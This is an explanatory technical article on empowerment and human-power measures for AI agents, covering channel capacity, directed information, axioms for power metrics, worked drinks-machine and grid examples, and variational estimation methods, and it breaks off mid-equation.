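# Empowerment as an objective for AI agents: definitions, axioms and the measurement of human power

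## What does empowerment mean, and what mathematics does it need?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 in *Empowerment*, which treats an agent's actions as signals sent into the world and defines its empowerment as the amount of information, in bits, that those signals can carry into its later sensor readings. They wanted a measure that any organism or machine could use to decide which situations to prefer, without a designer having to write a new one for every task.

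Some AI researchers have since applied the idea to people. They ask whether "having more control over what happens" can be quantified and, if so, whether a designer could build an AI agent that aims to increase it for the people around it. Such an agent is appealing partly because it would not have to find out what each person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that human goals change, that observation cannot fully determine them, and that any prediction of them stays uncertain. Another motivation is the worry that people may hand control to AI systems through many small transfers, each unremarkable by itself. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that avoiding this requires some way to track the power people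 still have.

### Three things the word covers

The oldest use of the term concerns an agent's influence on its own future. Klyubin and his co-authors started from the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account. Each is a specific sign of doing well, and more of any of them means more options. Players of the board game Othello had found something similar when they began counting "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

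Counting the available actions is too crude in general, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues treat results as different only if the agent's own sensors can distinguish them. Turning a page with the left hand or the right reveals the same page, but it feels different. A person who can make a particular neuron fire, but never perceives any effect of it, gains no empowerment from that ability. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give an everyday example: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They call the common element in such preferences preparedness. This work is about how organisms and robots might behave when they have no particular task, and it does not include an assistant.

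In a later use, an assistant tries to raise a person's influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace this to a 2017 proposal by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani for a language-free replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics, in which the robot keeps the human's empowerment high. The quantity is the same as before, but the robot now computes it for the human's actions instead of its own. If the assistant's model is wrong and it overrates the person's options, it may rearrange that person's surroundings because of the mistake, whereas a robot that overrates its own options mostly misleads itself.

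Empowerment can also mean a person's ability to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham object that the 2005 quantity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key part of power. They draw on Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare and define a person's power using the probabilities that the person would reach each of many possible goals. For example, someone locked in a room with twenty working lamp switches can produce over a million patterns of light. They would score fairly high on a measure of influence even though they cannot leave the room.

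Researchers use the word "empowerment" loosely. Heitzig and Potham, for example, use it in their title, but their equations define a goal-based measure. It is clearer to use "empowerment" alone for the 2005 quantity, "human empowerment" when an assistant computes that quantity for a person's actions, and "individual power" for the goal-based measure.

### States, actions and policies

All of these measures require a model of how the world changes. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something an agent can do in that state. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, if a person is outside a door that sticks, the two states are outside and inside. Pushing takes the person inside with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves them where they were, while waiting changes nothing.

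A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the policy "always push", the person is inside after one step with probability 0.8 and after two steps with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Under the policy "toss a coin and push on heads", the probability of being inside after one step is 0.4. The model has the Markov property, so the next state depends only on the present state and action. If each push loosened the door a little, the modeller would include the number of pushes so far in the state.

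With more than one agent the model becomes a Markov game: everyone acts at the same time, and the next state depends on all the actions together. Write $h$ for the person and $r$ for the assistant (the papers often call it the robot). The transition probability is then $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$, where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, and $a_h$ and $a_r$ the two actions. Suppose an assistant stands behind the sticking door and can either pull the handle or stand idle. A push together with a pull always opens the door; a push alone still works with probability 0.8. If the assistant pulls a quarter of the time, the person's push succeeds with probability

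$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.85.$$

For the person, the assistant's policy now affects what happens when they try the door, just as the door's own properties do. If the assistant leaned against the door, the figure would fall to zero. In all the formal work, an assistant's policy raises or lowers a person's power in this way, by changing what the person's actions lead to.

The person's policy may depend on a goal, since someone who wants to go in will push and someone who wants to stay out will wait. Heitzig and Potham give the assistant no knowledge or beliefs about which goal the person holds. The assistant has the transition probabilities and a human behaviour model, which gives the probability of each human action for each possible goal. Nobody in the game receives a reward from outside. In assistance games, an older framework, the assistant instead tries to learn the person's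 true utility function (a score for every outcome) by interacting with them. Heitzig and Potham's approach depends heavily on the behaviour model, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

When everyone follows their policies, the resulting sequence of states is a trajectory, $\tau = (S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_T)$, and the number of steps $T$ is the horizon.

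### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The 2005 quantity uses mathematics from telegraphy. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon measured information by a logarithm so that quantities add up as an engineer expects. One relay with two stable positions stores one bit. Ten relays have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint positions, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so they store ten bits.

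Entropy extends this to outcomes that are not equally likely. For probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and it measures how uncertain someone is before they see the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have about 1.46 bits, a little under the 1.58 of three equal ones. A certain outcome has none.

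Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Suppose a panel has four switches and two lamps. Two of the switches light the red lamp and the other two light the green one. A person presses one switch, each with probability 1/4. Before the press an observer is 1 bit uncertain about the lamp; after learning which switch the person pressed, the observer has no uncertainty left. The mutual information is 1 bit. It comes out the same from the other end: the choice of switch has 2 bits of entropy, and seeing the lamp leaves 1. If the wiring fails and the lamps light at random, the mutual information falls to 0, though all four switches are still there to press.

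Because mutual information is symmetric, it doesn't show whether one variable causes the other. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that hold when someone intervenes and sets the action freely, which can differ from those an onlooker would record.

Mutual information also depends on how often the person uses each action. Take a panel with two switches and one lamp. The "off" switch always leaves the lamp dark, and the "on" switch lights it only half the time. If the person picks each switch with probability 1/2, the lamp carries about 0.311 bits about the choice. If the person picks the faulty "on" switch only 40% of the time, the figure rises to about 0.322 bits, and no other proportion does better. This best value is the channel capacity:

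$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

A channel here is the table of probabilities from inputs to outputs, and its capacity depends only on that table. If the person never touches the "on" switch, the mutual information is 0 but the capacity is still 0.322 bits, because capacity measures what someone could do with the panel, regardless of what they actually do. Without noise, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so the prisoner with twenty lamp switches has a capacity of exactly 20 bits.

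Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telegraph has to work for whatever message the sender picks. When capacity is applied to agents, it likewise doesn't depend on whether anybody cares about the outcomes. This is a strength in a measure that should serve both a bacterium and a robot. The main dispute between the older and newer definitions is whether it is also a strength in a measure of human power.

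### Discounting

Measures that look several steps ahead usually give less weight to later events, multiplying an event's value by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an event that is certain to happen in three steps counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. A single attempt with an 80% chance of success one step from now counts as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the slow, certain route scores slightly higher. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the order reverses, because the certain route counts as 0.512 and the single attempt as 0.64.

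Heitzig and Potham use two such factors. One discounts a person's goals, because goals can become irrelevant while the person waits. The other determines how the assistant weighs people's power now against their power later. Discounting is optional when an interaction has a fixed, short horizon, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set the factor to 1 in their worked cases.

### What an axiom does

An axiom in a theory of measurement is a requirement that any acceptable formula must meet. Shannon's entropy is the standard example. He required that the measure change continuously with the probabilities and increase with the number of outcomes when these are equally likely. He also required that the total stay the same when one choice is split into two successive choices, with the second weighted by how often it arises.

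Another possible measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the largest probability. It is continuous, and for $n$ equally likely outcomes it gives $1 - 1/n$, which grows with $n$. For the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 it gives 1/2. But the same outcomes can arise from a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Adding the uncertainty of the toss to half the uncertainty of the second choice gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The two results differ, so this measure fails the requirement about splitting. Entropy gives 1.46 bits either way, and Shannon proved that no other formula meets all of his requirements, apart from a choice of unit.

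The same method can be used to choose a measure of power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose the axiom that adding a goal the person cannot possibly reach must leave their power unchanged. This rules out the average probability of success, because a person certain to reach their one possible goal scores 1, and adding an impossible goal lowers the average to 1/2. Adding the probabilities instead of averaging them satisfies this axiom but fails another requirement, that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can only choose between two coin tosses. The sum is 2 in both cases, since the certain outcomes give 1 + 1 and the coin tosses offer four outcomes with probability 1/2 each.

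How well a derivation from axioms supports a formula depends on the axioms and on how many other formulas also satisfy them. Shannon said that his theory did not need the uniqueness theorem and that the real justification of the definitions would "reside in their implications". Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow a whole family of formulas for the chance of attaining a single goal. They pick the simplest, which they think is more honest than inventing stricter axioms to force the result. Still, the method makes disagreement easier to locate, because anyone who dislikes a formula derived this way has to name the axiom they would give up, or the choice they would have made differently where the axioms didn't settle it.

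### A device with two buttons

The measures can disagree even in a very small world, such as a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. Each button delivers its own drink 90% of the time and the other drink the rest of the time.

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Tea button | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coffee button | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The machine has three states: waiting for a press, tea served and coffee served. One press ends the interaction, so the discount factor can stay at 1. The goal set, which contains the goals the person might hold, has two members: getting tea and getting coffee. A person who knows how the machine works and makes no mistakes presses the button for the drink they want.

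The 10% in the table is the machine's error. A person who misreads the labels or presses out of habit adds their own error, which is part of their policy and doesn't change the table. An assistant could repair the machine, which would raise the 0.9 towards 1. It could also swap the buttons' wires, so that the tea button gives coffee 90% of the time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a close variant in which the intended outcome also occurs 90% of the time, but the other 10% is a breakdown that looks the same whatever the person wanted. When the drinks machine fails, it instead serves a drink that someone else might have chosen, so an onlooker who sees only a cup of coffee cannot be sure whether the person wanted coffee or tea.

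## How is empowerment defined as the capacity of a channel?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of a channel. The channel's input is a sequence of actions, and its output is the agent's own sensor reading after the last action.

### The 2005 definition

Write $A^n = (A_1, \ldots, A_n)$ for a sequence of $n$ actions, $O_n$ for the sensor reading after the last of them, and $s$ for the state in which the agent starts. The $n$-step empowerment of that state is

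$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; O_n \mid s).$$

To compute empowerment, a modeller lists every possible sequence of $n$ actions and works out what the sensors would read after each. The modeller then looks for the probability distribution over sequences that makes the final reading carry the most information about which sequence the agent chose. With five actions and three steps, there are 5³ = 125 sequences, and the formula treats each one as a single action. Engineers call this "open-loop" because the agent commits to the whole sequence at the start and cannot change it in response to what it senses on the way. This form of the definition remains common, and *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses it to introduce empowerment.

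The formula contains no task, a choice that Salge and colleagues explain with an argument about evolution. Natural selection gives an organism feedback that is too sparse to fit its behaviour to every situation it might meet. A general sense of which situations are promising would help the organism before any particular problem arises, and would keep working if its body changed. So the measure also had to be computable from what the agent knows about its surroundings. The idea that real organisms have such a sense is a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues don't claim that the work on empowerment has settled it.

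Empowerment can be high in states that matter for a task, even when the agent has not been given that task. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi moves around a five-by-five grid, collects a passenger and delivers them. Central squares generally scored high and corners low, as one would expect from freedom of movement. The score also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because the taxi gains an extra way to change something in those places. The program had no instruction to deliver anybody, but its model included actions for picking up and dropping off and recorded where the passenger was, so the description of the world already contained part of the task.

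### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a deterministic world the capacity comes down to a count of outcomes, as with the prisoner's lamp switches. The agent reaches it by making every possible final reading equally likely, and the formula becomes

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of different readings the agent can reach}).$$

For example, an agent on a large square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Its sensors show which cell it is in, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but on open floor these lead to only 13 cells because some sequences end in the same place, such as north then east and east then north.

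| Position | Cells within 1 step | Empowerment | Cells within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The wall reduces the agent's empowerment by about half a bit with a two-step horizon. Klyubin and his colleagues ran the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze with a five-step horizon. Salge and colleagues reproduce the results, which range from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

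### The drinks machine

Noise makes results overlap, so counting them no longer works. The tea and coffee buttons each deliver the right drink 90% of the time. Once an observer knows which button the person pressed, the drink is still uncertain by

$$h(0.1) = -0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

whichever button it was. The person's choices can affect only the other term, the entropy of the drink itself, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when tea and coffee are equally likely. That happens when the person presses the two buttons equally often. The machine's capacity is therefore

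$$1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

Raising 2 to this power gives the effective number of outcomes, here about 1.44. A faultless machine would have a capacity of 1 bit, or two outcomes, so a 10% fault rate removes nearly half of the capacity.

Capacity depends on the kind of fault as well as its frequency. Suppose that in the faulty 10% of cases the machine showed an error light and served nothing. The observer would then learn the person's choice nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so the capacity would be 0.9 bits, even though the person gets the drink they asked for equally often from both machines. Swapping the original machine's wires would leave its capacity at 0.531 bits, although each button would then usually deliver the wrong drink. This is the starting point for the objection that capacity ignores goals.

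Symmetry made the best mixture easy to guess. For an irregular channel, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step. It starts with some probability $p(a)$ for each action. For each action it then computes how far that action's results differ from the average results under the current guess:

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(o \mid a')}.$$

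An action $a$ with distinctive results gets a large $d(a)$. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. The current estimate of the capacity is the average of the $d(a)$ values, weighted by the current probabilities.

Suppose we first guess that the person at the drinks machine presses tea 80% of the time. Tea then arrives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The tea button's results are close to this average, so its $d$ is 0.116, while the coffee button's is 1.324. The weighted average is 0.358 bits. Multiplying each button's probability by $2^d$ gives weights of 0.8 × 2^0.116 ≈ 0.867 for tea and 0.2 × 2^1.324 ≈ 0.501 for coffee. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the probability of pressing tea to 0.634.

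| Round | Probability of the tea button | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.358 bits |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.498 bits |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.526 bits |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.530 bits |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.531 bits |

The first guess must give every action some probability, because each update multiplies the previous value and a zero would stay zero. The number of action sequences is a bigger problem, since in the version that Jung and colleagues describe, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten, so learning agents rely on approximations, including variational estimates.

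### Why capacity and not equal use of every action

A simpler measure is the mutual information between actions and resulting states when the agent picks every action equally often. This avoids a search over action probabilities. Jung and colleagues show why it misleads with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose either state, but if it picks every action equally often, it reaches the second state only 1% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.056 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Capacity is the maximum mutual information, reached when the last action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest. It is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

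The simpler measure, which assumes equal use of all action sequences, gets worse as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues also describe a world with three states, the third of which is a dead end. In the second state the agent has two actions with different results, so over one step both measures give two effective outcomes. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, and many of them end in the dead state. The simpler measure now gives 1.14 effective outcomes, as if the agent had almost no choice. Capacity still gives 2, because redundant sequences don't affect the maximum. In the dead state every sequence has the same result, so both measures give one outcome, or zero bits. Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

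Using capacity also makes sense in principle. Empowerment describes a body in its surroundings before anyone has decided how the agent will behave, so there is no natural set of action frequencies to use. Even equal frequencies are not neutral, because they depend on how the modeller lists the actions. If the modeller lists one button press as fifty slightly different finger movements, the score under equal frequencies changes, but the capacity stays the same. However, capacity assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its options, so an action counts in full even if the agent would never find it. This assumption suits a robot with a complete model of its world better than a person at an unfamiliar control panel.

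### What the number depends on

Empowerment is always relative to a horizon. At a horizon of one step, a cell one step away from a long wall scores the same as open floor, since the agent can reach five cells from either. At two steps, the wall blocks one cell, so the agent can reach 12 cells instead of 13. A longer horizon therefore captures more of the environment's structure, up to a point. On an open ten-by-ten grid, an agent with 100 steps can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position scores the same 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful agents see no structure in the world worth responding to.

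Empowerment computed over a short horizon can still reflect the structure of the wider world. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to every other cell, a property that depends on the whole maze. Later work by Anthony and colleagues found a similar relation in random networks and in a grid with a pushable box, except when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon. No one had established in general when the relation holds, and it will always fail in a world whose rules change just beyond the horizon.

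The box also shows how much the score depends on the agent's sensors. An agent that can push the box but cannot perceive it gets the same score everywhere, as if the box were absent. If it can perceive the box, its score rises nearby, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent's actions have the same physical effects in both cases, but it can tell more of them apart when it perceives the box. An immovable box lowers the scores around it by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent perceives it. Better sensors do not always help a designer, though. An agent that could sense every action it had ever taken would tell all 25 two-step sequences apart, so it would score 4.64 bits in every cell, even in the corner.

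An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its present situation. Suppose someone swaps the wires of the drinks machine on half of all days, chosen at random. A person who can see which wiring is in use has a capacity of 0.531 bits every day. For a person who cannot see it, pressing "tea" produces tea half the time, and so does pressing "coffee", so a single press has a capacity of zero. A notice showing which wiring is in use could therefore raise this person's empowerment without any repair to the machine. Salge and colleagues, crediting Philippe Capdepuy, give the general rule that average empowerment is lowest for an agent with no information about the state, highest for one that knows the state exactly, and in between for one with partial information.

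### A score for states, not a way of behaving

The action probabilities found by the maximisation are used to calculate empowerment, not to choose the agent's actions. In the corner of the grid, the best mixture gives each of the six reachable cells, including the corner itself, a probability of 1/6. An agent guided by empowerment computes the score of each neighbouring cell and moves to the one with the highest score. With a two-step horizon, the agent can reach six cells from the corner, eight from the next cell along the wall, and eleven from the cell diagonally inward from the corner. It therefore steps along the wall, then away from it, and continues until it reaches open floor, where all the scores are equal.

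Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish the actions an agent takes from the "probing" action sequences that are used in the calculation but never carried out. The distinction also applies when an assistant computes a person's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising policy as a way to score the state, separate from their model of what the person will do. An assistant that uses this score therefore isn't predicting that the person will act at random.

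### When later actions can respond

An agent that follows a fixed script cannot correct for surprises. For example, suppose a person is crossing a bridge and three gusts of wind come one after another, each equally likely to blow from the left or the right. The person sees each gust only as it arrives and must lean against it or fall. If they get across, they can open any of sixteen doors.

Someone who decides on every lean before setting out survives all three gusts with probability 1/8, whatever they choose. If they survive, the final reading reveals which of the sixteen doors they picked, which is 4 bits of information. Otherwise it reveals nothing. By the 2005 definition, the start of the bridge therefore scores 4/8 = 0.5 bits. A sheltered room with two doors scores 1 bit, so an agent that follows the measure would prefer the room, even though a person who watches the wind on the bridge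 can reach any of the sixteen doors every time.

For this kind of agent researchers use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For a trajectory of states $\tau = (S_0, \ldots, S_T)$ it is

$$I(A \to \tau \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1, \ldots, A_t; S_t \mid S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1}).$$

Directed information is the sum, over all steps, of how much the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states already revealed. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

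Ordinary mutual information would overstate the person's influence here. If the person always leans correctly and picks a door at random, their actions and the trajectory share 7 bits, 3 about the gusts and 4 about the door. But the 3 bits about the gusts come from the person responding to the wind, which they don't control. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the mutual information always equals the sum of the flow from actions to states and the flow from states back to actions. On the bridge, 4 bits flow from actions to states and 3 flow back, and only the 4 count as the person's influence.

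The closed-loop capacity of the bridge is slightly higher than 4 bits, because the measure treats a deliberate fall as an outcome like any other. The person can choose to fall at any of the three gusts, which adds three outcomes to the 16 others they can bring about at will, and log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25.

The value rises from 0.5 to 4.25 because actions can now respond to events and the measure covers the whole trajectory instead of just the last reading. Watching the whole trajectory of someone who follows a script reveals 1 bit at the first lean, another bit in the half of cases where they survive it, and so on, up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 4/8 = 2.25 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the closed-loop form is never smaller than the open-loop or last-reading forms, because its policies include scripts and the trajectory includes the last state. They use it for the person in their model, who sees the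 state while acting. As with the sticking door, the assistant's behaviour counts as part of the environment.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected open-loop and closed-loop empowerment to differ little in most scenarios, and weighed that against the much heavier computation the closed-loop version requires. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives a case where the difference is severe. In its noisy grid world, an agent in the centre that follows a fixed sequence of actions is more likely to be reset the longer the sequence is. Open-loop scores are therefore highest inside a corridor in one corner, while closed-loop scores are highest around the centre. The paper concludes that researchers should not use open-loop policies even to measure empowerment.

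Tiomkin and colleagues define "process empowerment", which measures an agent's influence through its choice of whole policies instead of fixed sequences of actions. They derive equations for computing its exact value, whereas earlier closed-loop work gave bounds and estimates. They warn that the problem doesn't simply reduce to the textbook capacity of a channel with feedback. Process empowerment guided agents more robustly than the open-loop measure in tests that included a windy bridge, a hallway with obstacles and noise, and a race in which another agent occasionally interfered.

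The experiments were designed to bring out the difference and use only discrete environments, so the results don't show how often it matters elsewhere. In deterministic worlds the two measures agree exactly. Open-loop empowerment is most likely to fall short where noise can push an agent into an irreversible state, or where the environment contains someone who reacts, as it does whenever a person works beside an assistant.

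### Plasticity

The 3 bits that flowed from the wind to the person are called plasticity. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, maximised over whichever set of environments the modeller chooses. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. To measure plasticity over any stretch of an agent's life, they generalise directed information to windows that may start at different times and have different lengths.

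They apply the same generalisation to empowerment and present the 2005 definition as the special case in which agents follow scripts. The 2005 definition does not exactly fit this description, because their proof uses all the observations in the window, whereas the 2005 formula, as they state it, uses only the last one. On the bridge, using all the observations gives 2.25 bits, and using only the last gives 0.5 bits.

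Abel and colleagues' main result about agents is a trade-off between the influence an agent exerts and the influence exerted on it. Over a given window, the two add up to at most the information that the agent's actions and observations share. Over $n$ steps, their sum therefore cannot exceed $n$ times the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, a coin toss sets the light whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn most from the light there. The mouse has most control at the other end, where the lever completely determines the light.

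The bound applies to one particular agent in one environment, so it limits the influence the agent actually exerts, which may be well below its capacity. It also holds only when both quantities refer to the same window, so an agent could still alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, even one that reacts to everything it sees, because its past actions already determine what it will observe. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version of plasticity based on an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions would avoid this.

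The "mirror" in their title comes from treating the environment as an agent. Each side observes what the other does, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. If Bob is instead an assistant working for Alice, her influence over it still equals its plasticity, so she has no influence if it ignores everything she does.

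## How do learning agents estimate and pursue empowerment?

Learning agents estimate empowerment from experience because they rarely have the table that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs, which gives the probability of every outcome for every action sequence. In a large world, the table would be too big to use. According to Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the computation needed for an exact calculation grows with the number of action sequences times the square of the number of states. The number of states can be an even bigger obstacle than the number of sequences. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, which is more than 10¹²⁰.

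### Predicting the action from the outcome

Mutual information is the same from either end, so one can ask how well the outcome identifies the actions that led to it:

$$I(A^n; O_n \mid s) = H(A^n \mid s) - H(A^n \mid O_n, s).$$

The first term is easy to compute because the agent decides how often to try each sequence. The second depends on $p(a \mid o, s)$, the true probability of each action sequence $a$ given the starting state $s$ and the outcome $o$, which the agent can't compute directly because it doesn't know how the world produces outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende replace this probability with a decoder, a neural network that takes the starting state and outcome and assigns a probability $q(a \mid o, s)$ to each sequence.

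No decoder can earn a better average logarithmic score than the true probabilities:

$$\sum_a p(a \mid o, s) \log_2 p(a \mid o, s) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a \mid o, s) \log_2 q(a \mid o, s).$$

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they agree. Averaged over outcomes, the left side equals $-H(A^n \mid O_n, s)$. Replacing that term with the decoder's average score gives a lower bound that Barber and Agakov had derived:

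$$I(A^n; O_n \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A^n \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A^n \mid O_n, s)\right].$$

In the drinks machine example, each button is pressed half the time, so the first term is 1 bit. A decoder is given the drink and assigns some probability to the matching button, which is the one that was actually pressed in 90% of cases.

| Probability given to the matching button | Lower bound |
|---|---|
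| 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.363 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.323 bits |

The bound reaches the true value of 0.531 bits when the decoder's confidence matches the machine's reliability. An overconfident decoder gives a looser bound because its rare mistakes sharply lower its average score. To compute the bound, the agent only has to try actions, record what happens and average the decoder's scores.

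Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns from recorded attempts to predict which actions led to each outcome. The agent then chooses sequences more often if the decoder identifies them well, weighting each by 2 to the power of its average score. With a perfect decoder, this is exactly the Blahut–Arimoto update, so starting from 80% tea gives the same weights as before, 0.867 and 0.501. Mohamed and Rezende also limit the entropy of the probing distribution and train another network to output the estimate for any state directly. That network can overestimate or underestimate, so the final number is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

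They compared their estimates with exact values in rooms of at most 400 states, using five actions, a five-step horizon and only images as input. In a world of two connected rooms, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. The estimates also peaked where the exact values did, such as at the centre of a large room.

In larger worlds the agent moved one step at a time towards higher estimated empowerment. In a maze filling with lava, it built a wall across a corridor and survived. In another world, estimated empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then around the door that the key opened. Exact values could not be computed in the largest of these worlds, so the evidence for those estimates is that the agent's behaviour looks sensible. As with the taxi, the designers had supplied useful actions, such as laying a brick.

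Robot motors raise a further problem because they accept a continuous range of commands. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) approximated the possible outcomes with Gaussian distributions, which replaces much of the sampling with formulas. Their empowerment estimate for a simulated pendulum was highest when it stood upright and still. They gave the program the pendulum's true dynamics, so they did not test whether it could learn them.

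### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende's decoder still predicts a fixed script of actions, which is a poor measure in noisy worlds. *Variational Intrinsic Control* therefore changed the channel's input. The agent chooses a skill $z$, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop, and the output is the state $S_f$ in which the skill ends. (The paper calls this an "option".) The bound keeps its form:

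$$I(Z; S_f \mid s_0) \;\ge\; H(Z \mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Z \mid s_0, S_f)\right].$$

Each time the agent finishes a skill, it receives the reward $\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability that it picks that skill. The reward is high if the final state makes clear which skill the agent used. Any reinforcement learning method can then train the skills to end in different states.

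In one test, an agent on a grid had 30 skills and chose among them with equal probability. After each step, it had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction. The agent earned log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of reward if the decoder identified the skill with certainty, and nothing if the decoder did no better than chance. It learned skills that steered it towards different small areas of the grid and corrected for the pushes.

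Unlike the 2005 definition of empowerment, *Variational Intrinsic Control* measures only what the agent has learned to do, on the grounds that an option it cannot learn to use has no value to it. The estimate can therefore rise during training even if the environment doesn't change. Researchers also often fix the probability of each skill, as *IR-VIC* (2019) does, instead of searching for the best distribution, so the estimate can fall below the channel's capacity.

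Randomness in the environment can also distort learning. *Variational Intrinsic Control* included a second algorithm that does not use an explicit list of skills. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that random environments bias this algorithm's reward and lead it to inferior solutions. Adding a model of the environment's transitions reduced the bias.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method of this kind. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for doing so, and on several benchmark tasks one of the learned skills solved the task. DIAYN maximises $I(S; Z)$, the information that the states visited along the way carry about the skill. This formula has no starting state, so it scores an agent's whole set of skills rather than particular situations.

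### Goals as a special case

Skills that end in different places look much like goals. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection exact. Suppose the label $z$ is itself a target position, and the decoder is a fixed Gaussian centred on the agent's actual position $s$. Its logarithm is then, up to a constant,

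$$\log q(z \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert z - s \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

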